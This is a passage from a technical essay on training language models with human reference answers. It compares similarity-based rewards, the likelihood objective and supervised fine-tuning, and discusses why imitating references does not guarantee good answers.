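BLEU gives no credit for a good paraphrase. Wang, Wong and Belkin (2025), in *RLSR*, instead used the cosine similarity between the embeddings of the model's answer and the reference as the reward. They trained three models on 100,000 examples from each of two datasets, Tülu and Infinity, and compared the results with SFT on the same examples.

The next table gives their results on AlpacaEval, a benchmark on which a language model judges each answer against one from a fixed opponent. The figures are win rates in per cent, corrected for the judge's tendency to favour longer answers. The embedding model used for these rewards was small, with 33 million parameters.

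| Model and dataset | SFT | Embedding reward | SFT, then embedding reward |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Llama-3.1-8B, Tülu | 4.1 | 8.6 | 10.8 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, Tülu | 8.3 | 16.4 | 15.7 |
| Qwen2.5-32B, Tülu | 14.1 | 19.1 | 19.4 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, Infinity | 14.9 | 11.2 | 24.7 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, Infinity | 21.0 | 26.3 | 30.7 |
| Qwen2.5-32B, Infinity | 37.1 | 35.9 | 45.3 |

The embedding reward alone beat SFT in four of the six cases, and in five with a much larger embedding model of 8 billion parameters. SFT followed by the embedding reward beat SFT alone in all six cases with either embedding model. Wang and colleagues did not compare this combination with a longer run of SFT, so some of the gain may come from the extra training. Without the length correction, the 32-billion-parameter model trained on Tülu did slightly worse with the embedding reward (10.3%) than with SFT (10.9%).

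The embedding reward did much less than SFT to improve Llama's score on IFEval, another of their benchmarks, which uses instructions that a program can check, such as a word limit. Llama followed 18% of these instructions before training, 58% after SFT on Tülu, and only 21% after training with the embedding reward. An answer of 120 words means much the same as one of 100, so their embeddings could easily be too similar to show that one breaks a word limit. That can't be the whole explanation, though, because the same reward raised Llama's score from 58% to 63% when SFT came first.

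The starting model's ability probably explains the difference. Reinforcement learning can only strengthen what the model already does some of the time. If none of its eight answers to a prompt follows the instruction, no reward can pick out one that does. SFT doesn't have this limit, because the reference shows the model what to do. The 7-billion-parameter Qwen model already followed 42% of the instructions, and the embedding reward raised this to 54%, close to the 57% it reached with SFT.

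### Rewarding only parts of the reference

BLEU and embeddings treat the whole reference as the target. Jiang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *From Verifiable Dot to Reward Chain*, tried to reward only the parts that matter. In their method, RLVRR (reinforcement learning with verifiable reference-based rewards), a language model lists the key points that an answer must cover. For each point, it picks out short keywords from the reference, which together make up about 15% of the reference text. The same language model writes small programs that check an answer's style, including its length and formatting. The reward is the average of a content score and a style score.

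For key point $m$, let $K_z^m$ be the sequence of keywords in the reference and $K_y^m$ the sequence of those keywords that occur in the model's answer, repeats included. With $M$ key points, the content score is

$$r_c = \frac{1}{M} \sum_{m=1}^{M} \frac{\mathrm{len}\big(\mathrm{LCS}(K_z^m, K_y^m)\big)}{\max\big(\mathrm{len}(K_z^m),\, \mathrm{len}(K_y^m)\big)},$$

where LCS is the longest common subsequence, the same kind of match that ROUGE-L uses, here applied to keywords only.

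Suppose a reference has one key point with three keywords. An answer that uses each keyword once, in the right order, scores 3/3. An answer that goes through all three twice scores only 3/6, because every repeat increases the denominator. Jiang and colleagues also tried a simpler score, the share of keywords that appear anywhere in the answer, which would give both answers full marks. The model trained with this simpler score learned to exploit it by writing extremely long answers that were bound to contain the keywords. It averaged 17.8 over five benchmarks, compared with 31.1 for the full method.

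The full method did better than all the alternatives in the main comparison. These are averages over the same five benchmarks for two Qwen models that had not yet learned to chat:

| Training | Qwen2.5-3B | Qwen2.5-7B |
|---|---:|---:|
| Starting model | 9.6 | 11.6 |
| SFT, 10,000 examples | 26.7 | 36.3 |
| SFT, 100,000 examples | 30.5 | 38.5 |
| BLEU reward | 23.8 | 31.6 |
| Likelihood reward | 27.5 | 36.7 |
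| Reward model | 28.8 | 37.3 |
| Keywords and style (RLVRR) | 31.1 | 39.8 |

Training with each reward used the same 10,000 prompts as the smaller SFT run. The likelihood reward, which scores an answer by the probability the model gives to the reference, did only slightly better than SFT, and BLEU did clearly worse than SFT.

Choosing the keywords at random, as 15% of the reference's words excluding common ones such as "the", lowered the smaller model's average from 31.1 to 27.0. Removing the content score lowered it to 18.1, and removing the style score lowered it to 28.3. So the reference contains useful information about both content and presentation, and a score that counts every word equally misses much of it.

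But keywords are still matched as text. In the warfarin example, suppose the keywords are "not take", "ibuprofen" and "warfarin". Answer A, which tells the person to take ibuprofen, contains the last two and gets a content score of 2/3. Answer B, the safe and helpful one, contains none of them and gets 0. RLVRR uses three references and takes the best match for each key point, but this would help B only if one of the references shared its wording.

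Jiang and colleagues also measured how closely the answers resembled the references, using the cosine similarity of their embeddings. On training prompts, the SFT model's answers were slightly more similar to the references than the RLVRR model's (0.85 against 0.84). On new prompts, the RLVRR model's answers were slightly more similar (0.78 against 0.76), and that model also scored better on the benchmarks.

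*Faithful Activation Verbalization* (Zhao, He and colleagues, 2026) describes an experiment in which resembling the reference diverged from preserving its meaning. While a language model reads a text, it computes long lists of numbers called activations. A second model had to reconstruct the text from these activations. The reference was the original text, so its quality was not in doubt. Zhao and colleagues had the second model write several reconstructions, scored them, and trained it to favour the higher-scoring ones.

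Training on the overlap in names and numbers raised that overlap from 0.232 to 0.242, but barely changed how well another language model could answer questions about the original text using only the reconstruction. Its score went from 0.254 to 0.249 on questions about the main point and from 0.335 to 0.338 on questions about details. Training instead on how well the reconstruction answered the question about the main point raised both scores, to 0.363 and 0.422, but lowered the overlap in names and numbers to 0.201.

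This evidence is limited. The overlap rose by only 0.01, so we can't infer much about the effect of a larger rise, and the same language model supplied the question-based reward and graded the final test. Still, the second run shows that a text can recover more of the meaning while matching fewer of the names and numbers.

### Why the results differ

The two experiments with BLEU as a reward got opposite results on Qwen2.5-7B. The BLEU reward beat one pass of SFT by 4.6 points in Chang and colleagues' study, but lost to SFT by 4.7 points in Jiang and colleagues' study. Much of this difference may come from how strong the SFT run was. When Chang and colleagues ran SFT for 1,250 steps, the BLEU reward no longer beat it.

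The choice of prompts also matters. In a smaller experiment with 1,000 prompts, Chang and colleagues varied how closely the starting model's answers matched the references, as measured by BLEU. Training on the lowest-scoring prompts raised the average from 34.3 to 45.3. Training on random prompts raised it to 40.7, and training on the highest-scoring prompts lowered it slightly, to 33.4. Jiang and colleagues chose their prompts at random, after removing some whose keywords and style checks didn't fit the reference.

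One likely reason is that a model that hasn't been trained to chat sometimes gives answers unrelated to the question. When asked for headlines about renewable energy, the untrained Qwen model produced a programming exercise about baskets of fruit. BLEU easily separates such an answer from a list of headlines, but it is much worse at picking up the finer differences between answers that are all on topic. So a large gain for a model that started out weak doesn't show that making its answers resemble the reference even more would keep helping.

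BLEU may run out of useful signal sooner than a reward model does. When Chang and colleagues went from the 1,000 hardest prompts to the 5,000 hardest, the BLEU result fell from 45.3 to 44.6, while the reward model result rose from 44.1 to 45.9. These differences are small, and the added prompts were also easier, so the length of training may not be the cause. Reward models also have problems when training pushes them too far. RLVRR still helped a model that was already good at chatting. It raised the average score of Qwen's own 7-billion-parameter chat model from 41.0 to 46.4, compared with 44.5 for a reward model.

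References from different writers gave very different results. Chang and colleagues trained the same Qwen model on 1,000 prompts with BLEU as the reward, changing only the references. The model averaged 45.3 with the references that came with the prompts, and between 41.2 and 42.9 with references from four language models, including Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Gemini 2.5 Pro ranked highest of the writers on Chatbot Arena, but with its references the model averaged only 34.6, barely above its score before training. The most likely reason is length. Gemini's references averaged about 670 tokens, while training capped the model's answers at 512. Even the longest possible answer would lose about a quarter of its score to BLEU's brevity penalty, so the reward would strongly favour longer answers.

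None of these experiments cleanly tests what happens when a model learns to resemble answers that people wrote. In Chang and colleagues' experiment, people wrote 45.2% of the references that came with the original 50,000 prompts. More than half of these came from FLAN v2, a collection of older language-task datasets rewritten as instructions, which most people wouldn't think of as carefully written demonstrations. Chang and colleagues think the human answers probably helped, but they didn't separate the effect of those answers from that of the other references. For RLVRR, GPT-4o-mini wrote all the references in the main experiments. Wang and colleagues call their references "human-labeled", but language models wrote most of the examples in Tülu 3, a recent version of one of their two datasets. The early summarisation studies come closer to a clean test, and in those, training for ROUGE did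 worse than training on human judgments.

The judges also changed, with language models judging nearly all the open-ended answers in the recent work. The judge for all four of Chang and colleagues' benchmarks was an OpenAI model, and OpenAI models had also written many of the references. Such a judge may give higher scores to the style of related models. If so, resembling their answers would raise a model's score without making people like its answers more. When Jiang and colleagues used Llama 3 70B instead of GPT-4o-mini to write the references and supply the keywords and checks, RLVRR's average on the smaller Qwen model fell from 31.1 to 28.9 and SFT's from 26.7 to 24.8. The new references may have been worse, or the judge may have given lower scores to their style.

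In a small test by Chang and colleagues, two of the paper's co-authors compared answers to 120 prompts from the BLEU-trained Qwen model and the one trained with a reward model, without knowing which was which. One rated the BLEU-trained model's answer better or tied in 67.5% of cases, and the other did so in 52.5%. The second co-author preferred the other model's answer in the remaining 57 cases, so if they called more than six ties, they preferred that model's answers more often than the BLEU-trained model's. On the 63 pairs where neither co-author called a tie, their agreement was only fair, with a Cohen's kappa of 0.34 (0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement). They did not compare the BLEU-trained model with the SFT model, so the study has no human evidence on whether rewarding resemblance produces answers that people prefer to those from SFT.

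## Why does a high likelihood for human answers not guarantee good answers?

Most developers use SFT, which raises the likelihood of the reference answers directly rather than training on similarity scores. This avoids the problems with word overlap and embeddings. But a model can assign a high likelihood to good human answers and still write bad answers of its own.

Stiennon and colleagues list three causes. The loss treats important errors, such as made-up facts, the same as unimportant ones, such as picking a different synonym. It also rewards the model for giving probability to every human answer, including the poor ones. And when the model writes, it has to continue its own text, which may drift away from the human text it trained on. A fourth, statistical reason is that the loss is an average over answers that people wrote, so it is weak evidence about the other answers a model might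 produce.

### The loss does not weigh errors by harm

Take the ibuprofen reference again, "You should not take ibuprofen while you are on warfarin", and treat each word as one token. Suppose two models, P and Q, give the same probabilities to eight of the ten words and differ on the other two:

| | "not" | otherwise writes | "while" | otherwise writes |
|---|---:|---|---:|---|
| Model P | 0.50 | "take" | 0.99 | "when" |
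| Model Q | 0.99 | "take" | 0.50 | "when" |

These two words add $-\ln 0.5 - \ln 0.99 \approx 0.703$ to the loss of either model, so the models have the same loss and perplexity. Yet half of P's answers recommend ibuprofen, compared with 1% of Q's. Half of Q's answers use "when" instead of "while", which makes no practical difference.

More SFT would improve both models, but the training signal would be equally strong for "not" in P and "while" in Q. With the log loss, the gradient on the raw score of a reference token is proportional to $1 - p$, where $p$ is the probability the model already gives that token, and $1 - p$ is 0.5 for both words. With unlimited data and a flexible enough model, training could continue until every probability was right. In practice, it stops with some errors left, and the loss gives no extra weight to correcting the dangerous ones.

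Averaging over many writers helps only partly. If half of them would have written "when", Q's probabilities at that word are exactly right and P gives "while" far too much probability. P's average loss over the two words is about 3.0 nats and Q's is 0.7. The loss now ranks the models correctly, but 70% of the gap comes from the harmless choice between "when" and "while".

Changing the loss function helps on some tasks but not on others. In *Beyond Log Likelihood*, Li, Qiu and colleagues (2026) replaced $-\log p$ with other functions of $p$, mainly $1 - p$, which gives less weight to low-probability tokens. On five maths benchmarks, this raised the average accuracy of Qwen2.5-Math-7B from 22.7% to 36.5%. The two losses did about equally well on medical questions, and the log loss did better on text puzzles unlike anything in the pretraining data. Li and colleagues conclude that the best loss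 depends on how capable the model already is in the subject.

So the log loss is not always the best way to learn from references. But any loss that adds up the same function of each token's probability would still score P and Q equally, because their ten probabilities are the same. Giving less weight to unlikely tokens can even make the problem worse. Another version of the loss in the same study, which reached 38.2% on the maths benchmarks, ignores reference tokens with a probability below 0.2. If a model gave "not" a probability of only 0.1, this version would ignore the word that mattered most.

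### A good likelihood can hide bad samples

Theis, van den Oord and Bethge (2015), in *A Note on the Evaluation of Generative Models*, describe an argument about models that generate images, and it applies equally to text. Let $p$ be a model that predicts human answers very well and $q$ a model that writes nonsense. Build a third model that picks one of the two at random before each answer, using $p$ 1% of the time and $q$ 99% of the time. The probability it gives an answer $y$ is $0.01\,p(y) + 0.99\,q(y)$, which cannot be less than $0.01\,p(y)$. Therefore

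$$-\ln\big[0.01\,p(y) + 0.99\,q(y)\big] \;\le\; -\ln p(y) + \ln 100.$$

Suppose a model answers with nonsense 99% of the time and otherwise answers as a good model would. Its loss on a human answer is at most $\ln 100$, or 4.61 nats, higher than the good model's, however long the answer is. Over 200 tokens that is 0.023 nats per token, which would raise a perplexity of 5.00 to 5.12. The difference matters even less for images, where two models' log-likelihoods for a small picture can differ by thousands of nats.

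The same reasoning applies to milder, more plausible faults. If a share $b$ of a model's answers go wrong and the rest stay as they were, the loss rises by at most $-\ln(1 - b)$. For a model that gives bad advice in one answer out of ten, this limit is 0.105 nats, or about 0.0005 per token over 200 tokens. A developer who compared average losses would hardly notice. For Model P, which omits the warning half the time, the increase is $-\ln 0.5$, or 0.69 nats.

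Following the mixture through one human answer shows why it loses so little likelihood. Suppose $p$ gives each word of the answer three times the probability that $q$ does. At the start, the mixture predicts almost exactly as $q$ does. Each human word then makes it more likely, by Bayes' rule, that the text came from $p$. After five words, $p$ has 71% of the weight in the next prediction, and after ten it has 99.8%. The mixture loses about 4.3 of the 4.61 nats on the first five words and predicts the rest of the answer nearly as well as $p$ would. When the mixture writes by itself, it has no human words to shift the weight back to $p$, so an answer that starts as nonsense continues that way.

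Theis and colleagues note that such a mixture could still fill in missing pixels well, because the visible part of the picture plays the same role as the human words here.

A model with a poor likelihood can also produce good outputs. A lookup table of training images produces convincing pictures but gives new images a poor likelihood. Likewise, a program that always gave the same excellent answer to a question would give probability zero to every other wording. Readers might be very happy with that answer, but the program's loss on human answers worded differently would be infinite.

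Averaging also hides failures within a single text. Suppose a model gives 999 tokens a probability of 0.99 and the one crucial token a probability of 0.01. Its perplexity is 1.015, compared with 1.010 if it had predicted the crucial token as well as the others. *Perplexity Cannot Always Tell Right from Wrong* (2026) proves that if a model predicts some long enough sequence accurately and confidently, there is another sequence with very low perplexity that the model fails to predict correctly.

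A high likelihood does ensure that good answers can be found by sampling enough times. *The Coverage Principle* (Chen, Huang and colleagues, 2025) studies the share of answers in the training distribution that a model makes at least $N$ times less probable than they are in that distribution. It proves that best-of-n can succeed if and only if this share is small. In the mixture above, no answer is more than 100 times less probable than under $p$. A batch of 100 answers would contain at least one good one 63% of the time, and a batch of 500 would 99% of the time. The good answer must still be identified, either by a person or with a score.

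A lower loss does not reliably mean better answers. When Chen and colleagues trained models on a graph reasoning task, the KL divergence from the training distribution fell steadily, but coverage sometimes got worse. When the models could make many attempts at each problem, coverage predicted their success better than the KL divergence did.

### What closeness does guarantee

If the divergence is small enough, the model's answers must be nearly as good as the writers' answers. Suppose a reader's approval of an answer is a number $a(x, y)$ from 0 to 1. For a given prompt, the average approval of the model's answers can differ from that of the human answers by no more than the total variation distance between the two distributions. This is the largest difference between the probabilities they give to any set of answers. Pinsker's inequality, a standard result in information theory, limits this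 distance:

$$\big|\,\mathbb{E}_{y \sim \mu}[a(x,y)] - \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi_\theta}[a(x,y)]\,\big| \;\le\; \mathrm{TV}(\mu, \pi_\theta) \;\le\; \sqrt{\tfrac{1}{2}\,\mathrm{KL}(\mu \,\|\, \pi_\theta)}.$$

The divergence here is for the whole answer. The same limit holds on average over many prompts, with the average divergence on the right.

| KL for the whole answer (nats) | KL per token, 200 tokens | Largest possible difference in approval |
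|---:|---:|---:|
| 0.02 | 0.0001 | 0.10 |
| 0.10 | 0.0005 | 0.22 |
| 0.50 | 0.0025 | 0.50 |
| 2.00 | 0.0100 | 1.00 |
| 4.61 | 0.0230 | no guarantee |

At 4.61 nats the formula gives a limit of 1.52, which rules nothing out because approval cannot differ by more than 1. A better formula would not restore the guarantee. If the good and bad models in the mixture never write the same answer, the mixture's divergence from the good one is exactly 4.61 nats. A reader who approves of everything the good model writes and nothing the bad one writes would then give the mixture an average approval of 0.01.

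To guarantee approval within 0.1 of the writers' on a 200-token answer, the model's perplexity must be at most about 0.01% above the lowest possible value. Developers can't check whether a model meets this standard, because they don't know the distribution of human answers. As Chen and colleagues point out, they can estimate the loss, which is the divergence plus the entropy of the human answers, but not the divergence alone. For open-ended questions, the entropy may be most of the loss.

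The guarantee is even weaker for longer answers. A divergence of 0.01 nats per token limits the difference in approval to 0.22 for a 10-token answer but gives no useful limit for a 200-token one. Chen and colleagues prove that the whole-answer divergence after training can grow in proportion to length, even for a simple model with one adjustable parameter, and they found the same growth in their graph experiments.

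Imitating human writers closely also limits how much a model can improve on them. A model with zero divergence wins exactly half its comparisons with newly written human answers, because both answers come from the same distribution. Pinsker's inequality extends this to models that imitate almost perfectly. An answer's chance of beating a new human answer is between 0 and 1, so it can replace approval in the formula. With a divergence of 0.02 nats, the win rate must be between 40% and 60%.

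### How low-temperature sampling changes this

The 50% result assumes plain sampling, in which the model draws each token with exactly the probability it assigned. Developers often adjust these probabilities first. Adiwardana, Luong and colleagues (2020), in *Towards a Human-like Open-Domain Chatbot*, the paper on Google's chatbot Meena, give the usual formula. If $z_i$ is the model's raw score for token $i$, its probability at temperature $T$ is

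$$p_i = \frac{\exp(z_i / T)}{\sum_j \exp(z_j / T)}.$$

At $T = 1$, the probabilities don't change. At lower temperatures, likely tokens become more likely. For example, if two tokens have probabilities of 70% and 30%, these become 84% and 16% at $T = 0.5$. As $T$ approaches 0, the model always picks the most likely token.

Sampling at a low temperature can make a perfect imitator better than the writers it imitates. Suppose 70% of writers answer a question correctly with one word and 30% give the same wrong word. With plain sampling, the model is also right 70% of the time. At temperature 0, it is always right, so it beats the 30% who are wrong and ties with the rest. Its win rate is 65%, counting each tie as half a win. But if 70% of writers had given the wrong word, the model would always be wrong and its win rate would be 35%. Low temperature works like a majority vote, so it helps when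 the most common answer is also the best.

Depending on the temperature, a small change in the loss can also mean a large change in behaviour. If P's probability for "not" rises from 0.49 to 0.51, the loss falls by only 0.04 nats. At temperature 0, the same change takes the model from never giving the warning to always giving it.

Stiennon and colleagues used temperature 0 for all their models in the final human evaluations because it did better than higher temperatures. Even so, their 6.7-billion-parameter supervised model did not clearly beat the people it imitated. Labellers gave the top overall score of 7 to 20% of its summaries and 23% of the human reference summaries.

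Choosing the most likely answer can work much worse than sampling one at random from the model. Adiwardana and colleagues asked the chatbot Meena, "Why do you like the ocean?" With beam search, which looks for answers with the highest overall likelihood, the top two answers were "Why don't you like the ocean?" and "I don't like the ocean. I love the ocean." When they sampled answers at random instead, one mentioned snorkelling, a move to Hawaii and a degree in marine biology. That answer had a far lower likelihood than the beam-search answers, even after adjusting for length.

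### Errors that build on each other

During SFT, the model predicts each word of an answer from the human-written words before it. When P trains on the ibuprofen reference, it predicts the words after "You should not", even if it would have started the answer differently. When P answers a real question, it continues its own text, so any mistake becomes part of the text it uses to predict every later word.

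Researchers who study imitation learning, in which a system learns from an expert's recorded actions, have a classic bound on the damage. Ross and Bagnell proved it in 2010, and *Toward the Fundamental Limits of Imitation Learning* (2020) gives a short informal derivation. Suppose a task has $H$ steps, the expert always does the same thing in the same situation, and the learner has a chance $\varepsilon$ of making a mistake at each step. The probability that the first mistake comes at step $t$ is $\varepsilon(1-\varepsilon)^{t-1}$. In the worst case the learner never recovers and loses all the remaining $H - t + 1$ steps. The expected loss is then

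$$\sum_{t=1}^{H} \varepsilon(1-\varepsilon)^{t-1}(H - t + 1) \;\lesssim\; \min\{H,\ \varepsilon H^2\}.$$

Over 200 steps, with one mistake per 1,000 steps on average, the learner loses about 19 steps on average. If each mistake affected only one step, the average loss would be 0.2 steps. Doubling the length to 400 steps raises the average loss to about 71 steps, nearly four times as much. This is called compounding error.

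The assumption that the learner never recovers is pessimistic for language. A model that writes "when" for "while" can continue normally, and a model that starts an answer badly can correct itself in the next sentence. Still, the 2020 paper proves that, without further assumptions, no learning method can avoid the $H^2$ growth in the worst case, even if the learner can act on its own and ask the expert what to do.

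Foster, Block and Misra (2024), in *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?*, reply that the log loss can avoid it when some further assumptions hold. Older analyses counted mistakes at single steps. Foster and colleagues instead analyse the probability of the whole sequence. For text, the divergence for a complete answer is the sum of the divergences at each token:

$$\mathrm{KL}(\mu \,\|\, \pi_\theta) = \sum_{t} \mathbb{E}_{y_{<t} \sim \mu}\Big[\mathrm{KL}\big(\mu(\cdot \mid x, y_{<t}) \,\|\, \pi_\theta(\cdot \mid x, y_{<t})\big)\Big].$$

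Every term on the right uses human prefixes $y_{<t}$, just as SFT does. The left side compares the distributions of complete answers, including those the model writes on its own. If the total is small, Pinsker's inequality limits how much worse the model's own answers can be, and this limit already includes any effect of drift. The risk is that a small divergence per token adds up to a large total over a long answer.

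For an expert who always acts the same way, Foster and colleagues show that the shortfall in reward is at most proportional to

$$\frac{R \,\log|\Pi|}{n},$$

where $n$ is the number of demonstrations, $R$ is the range of the total reward, and $|\Pi|$ is the number of different models that training could choose from. The length $H$ does not appear. If a reader gives the whole answer one score on a fixed scale, $R$ does not grow with length either. If every step earns a separate reward, $R$ equals $H$ and the shortfall grows in proportion to length, but not to its square.

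The result assumes that the model uses the same parameters at every step, as language models do, and that it can reproduce the expert exactly. The second assumption is doubtful for human writers, who may rely on facts or experiences that the model has never come across. Foster and colleagues say their main results extend to models that can't match the expert, but they leave a full study of that case to others. Human writers also vary in what they write. For experts who act partly at random, Foster and colleagues prove that quadratic growth is sometimes unavoidable when every step earns a reward, unless the learner can recover from its mistakes.

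The experiments mostly agree with the theory. In a simulated walking task and an Atari game, the imitator did no worse relative to the expert as the task became longer. In simplified tests with language models, length made little difference overall, but the results were less clear.

Chen and colleagues later found a similar pattern for coverage. They prove that the model with the highest possible likelihood on the training data has a limit on its coverage errors that doesn't get worse with answer length. Their guarantee for stochastic gradient descent, the step-by-step method on which practical training is based, is weaker and depends on length. Rescaling the gradients removes this dependence. So whether long answers are worse may depend on how developers minimise the loss as well as on the loss itself.

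None of this work guarantees that a model trained by imitation will do better than the people it imitates. Foster and colleagues measure the model's shortfall against the expert, who need not be good. Even when errors don't compound, their result guarantees only that the model can come close to its writers' level.

### Does perplexity track quality in practice?

The arguments so far show that high likelihood can fail to produce good answers, but they don't show how often this happens. The best evidence in favour of likelihood comes from Meena, a chatbot that Adiwardana and colleagues trained to predict replies in social media conversations. They trained several versions, varying the size, design and length of training. Crowdworkers chatted with each version and marked whether each reply made sense and whether it was specific to the conversation. Each version's score was the average of the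 percentage of replies marked sensible and the percentage marked specific. Perplexity on unseen conversations accounted for 93% of the variation in this score ($R^2 = 0.93$). When the versions replied to a fixed set of 1,477 conversation openings instead, it accounted for 94%.

This strong relationship surprised the researchers because earlier work had found that automatic scores such as BLEU matched human ratings poorly. But all these versions were trained on the same data with the same kind of objective, and used the same sampling method. Under those conditions, a version with lower perplexity is usually just a better model. Theis and colleagues had raised this issue about an earlier study of images, which also found that likelihood correlated with human judgments. They warned that the correlation might disappear if the comparison included models trained for other objectives.

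The version of Meena with the lowest perplexity, 10.2, scored 72%. Without further training to lower perplexity, the researchers raised its score to 79% by tuning its sampling and filtering its replies, which closed half of the gap to the human score of 86%. They said it was unclear whether the score would keep rising as perplexity fell further. The score measures whether replies are sensible and specific, not which of two replies people prefer.

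Fine-tuning can improve a model's answers even as the model assigns lower likelihood to held-out human answers. Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022) trained the SFT models in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, the InstructGPT paper, for 16 epochs, or passes through the data. Loss on held-out human answers was lowest after one epoch and then rose, which is normally a sign to stop. But more epochs improved both the reward model's scores and human preference ratings. The paper mentions this only briefly and doesn't say how large the improvement was.

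*LIMA* (Zhou, Liu and colleagues, 2023) reports the same pattern in a 65-billion-parameter model fine-tuned on 1,000 examples. As training went on, the model's perplexity on 2,000 held-out answers from the question-and-answer site Stack Exchange rose, but its own answers improved. ChatGPT graded those answers, not people, which weakens this evidence. Also, only 400 of the 1,000 training examples came from Stack Exchange, so part of the rise in perplexity could reflect a move towards the style of the other 600.

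One likely explanation is that repeated training makes a model more confident, much as a lower temperature does. Suppose half of all writers begin an answer one way and half another, and both openings are equally good. A model that gives each a probability of 0.5 has an average loss of 0.69 nats on the opening. A model that gives one a probability of 0.9 and the other 0.1 has an average loss of 1.20 nats. The second model assigns a much lower likelihood to the human openings, but readers would see no drop in quality. If the extra confidence also removes some odd or careless wording, they would see an improvement.

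This would also explain why Meena and InstructGPT gave opposite results. A larger or better-trained Meena had learned more about conversation, which improved both its predictions and its replies. Training InstructGPT for extra epochs on the same demonstrations did little to help it predict a new person's wording, but could still make its answers more consistent.

*Massive Supervised Fine-tuning Experiments Reveal How Data, Layer, and Training Factors Shape* (2025) reports that models often did better after SFT on data that had low perplexity under the original model. Perplexity predicted the gains better than the length of the examples or their similarity in topic to the test. This finding helps developers choose references, but because the perplexity was measured before SFT, it doesn't show that a lower loss after SFT means better answers.

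Some researchers also use a second model to measure the perplexity of text that a model has written. This score is even easier to misread. *Hacking Generative Perplexity* (Franca and Tong, 2026) shows that a model can get the best possible score by always writing the one text to which the second model assigns the highest probability. Franca and Tong also wrote a program that repeats the 400 most common tokens in a fixed order. Its output, which began ", the. to of and a in", scored 19.6, better than the 20.7 of a trained model with over a billion parameters and not far from the 17.1 of real web text.

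Low perplexity of this kind does not guarantee factual accuracy either. *The Privacy-Hallucination Tradeoff in Differentially Private Language Models* (2026) compares ordinary fine-tuning with a method that protects the privacy of people in the training data. Models trained with this method often wrote text with lower average perplexity, but the ordinary model's text scored higher on an automatic test of factual accuracy.

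*EvoLM* (2025) provides the most direct recent test of held-out perplexity by comparing many models after fine-tuning. Across several reasoning tasks, a model's perplexity on held-out data had almost no correlation with its accuracy, while scores from a reward model predicted accuracy well. These tasks have right and wrong answers, so the result concerns correctness more than preference. But it is consistent with how developers had already started to choose models. Ouyang and colleagues chose their final SFT model by its reward-model score, and Zhou and colleagues chose theirs by reading its answers to 50 prompts.

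## What limits do the human reference answers themselves set?

Even if a model imitated its writers so well that nobody could tell its answers from theirs, its answers would still have every fault of the writers' answers. They could also have new faults, because the writers knew things that the model does not.

### Poor references

CNN/DailyMail is a widely used dataset of news articles with short reference summaries. Stiennon and colleagues asked labellers to rate several kinds of summary of these articles from 1 to 7. The last two rows of the table are for models fine-tuned on the reference summaries.

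| Summary | Average length (characters) | Overall quality |
|---|---:|---:|
| Human reference | 314 | 5.54 |
| First three sentences of the article | 475 | 6.23 |
| 6.7B supervised model | 300 | 5.40 |
| T5, a supervised model from Google | 316 | 5.92 |

Summaries that copied the first three sentences of the article scored higher than the human references, partly because they were longer and so covered more. But Stiennon and colleagues estimated that an opening cut to the length of the references would still score 5.68.

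They suspected a labelling error and checked 143 of the comparisons themselves. The labeller had rated the article's opening at least 3 points above the reference in 20 of them, and the reference at least 3 points above the opening in only 7. Of those 20 references, 13 left out a key point of the article and 10 contained information that wasn't in it. This is probably because the references are "highlights" from the news sites, written for readers who had already seen the headline. A model that imitates them perfectly will learn to leave out key points and add facts it has no source for.

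The Reddit references have a similar problem. In one post, a 20-year-old asks for tips before his first ever date. He had a girlfriend for three years, but he says they never actually dated. His own summary calls it the "First date after 3 years in a relationship" and says he is "terrified". Someone who read only the summary would probably think he was returning to dating after a break-up. The summary also overstates his fear, since the post says he is just "a bit scared", and excited too.

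The 6.7-billion-parameter supervised model's summary avoids both problems but leaves out that this is his first date, which is why he needs advice. The summary from the model trained on human feedback includes the line "Going on my first ever date tomorrow", the plan to cycle to the beach, and the fact that he is nervous and excited. It leaves out that the two have already met. Stiennon and colleagues chose this post because it is short, so the example illustrates the problem but doesn't show how common it is.

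Neither set of references was written to train a model. Stiennon and colleagues acknowledge that in a fair test of supervised learning, labellers would have spent as much time writing good summaries as they spent comparing them, but the team could not afford this. These results therefore show the limits of references that researchers found on the web. References written to train a model could be much better.

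### Do the best writers set a ceiling?

Meta paid vendors to produce reference answers for its second generation of open models. *Llama 2* (2023), the paper on those models, describes how the developers set aside millions of examples from other sources and used 27,540 from these vendors. The results improved notably but varied markedly between vendors.

The developers then compared 180 of the human answers with answers from the resulting SFT model. To their surprise, the model's answers were often competitive, and they decided to put more of their annotation effort into comparisons. The paper doesn't give a win rate for this check or mention whether the readers knew which answers came from the model.

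The paper also argues that SFT has a built-in limit. Even skilled annotators write very differently from one another, and the model learns this whole range, including the badly written answers. The model's performance is also "capped by the writing abilities of the most skilled annotators". The paper argues that annotators vary less when they compare two answers, and that they can recognise answers better than those they could write, just as people who can't paint can still judge a painting.

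The fine-tuning loss trains the model to imitate every reference answer, including the bad ones. If one reference in 20 is careless, a perfect imitator gives a careless answer one time in 20.

Whether the reference answers set an upper limit on a model's quality is less certain. When most writers are right, a model that imitates them perfectly can do better than the average writer if it is sampled at low temperature. A model can also learn chemistry from chemists and poetry from poets, and so do better across all subjects than any one of them. T5 scored 5.92, against 5.54 for its references, which shows that a supervised model can beat the average quality of what it was trained on.

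The claim that comparisons vary less is also only partly right, and the paper qualifies it with "arguably". Its annotators recorded how much better the chosen answer was. Meta's reward model for helpfulness picked the same answer as the annotator in 80.7% of the pairs marked "significantly better", but in only 54.7% of those marked "negligibly better" or "unsure", which is close to chance. Annotators also agreed with each other more when the two answers were clearly different. Comparisons are therefore good for removing careless answers but much less reliable for choosing between two good ones.

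### One reference, many good answers

Most prompts have many good answers. One of Llama 2's SFT prompts asks for a poem to help someone remember the first ten elements of the periodic table, and the dataset gives one poem. Thousands of other poems would work just as well, but the loss counts each one as wrong from the first word that differs.

Goldberg (2023), in *Reinforcement Learning for Language Models*, calls this the diversity argument against supervised learning. He finds it intuitive but not very convincing, because supervised learning works well in practice.

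A single reference is one draw from all the answers that people might write, which makes it a very poor sample for any one prompt. Supervised fine-tuning still works partly because it averages over thousands of prompts. Across those prompts, the references cover many writers and styles, and what the model learns from one prompt carries over to others.

Collecting several references for each prompt covers more of the good answers. If a prompt has 20 equally good and equally common answers, one reference covers 5% of them, five cover about 23% on average, and 20 cover about 64% on average.

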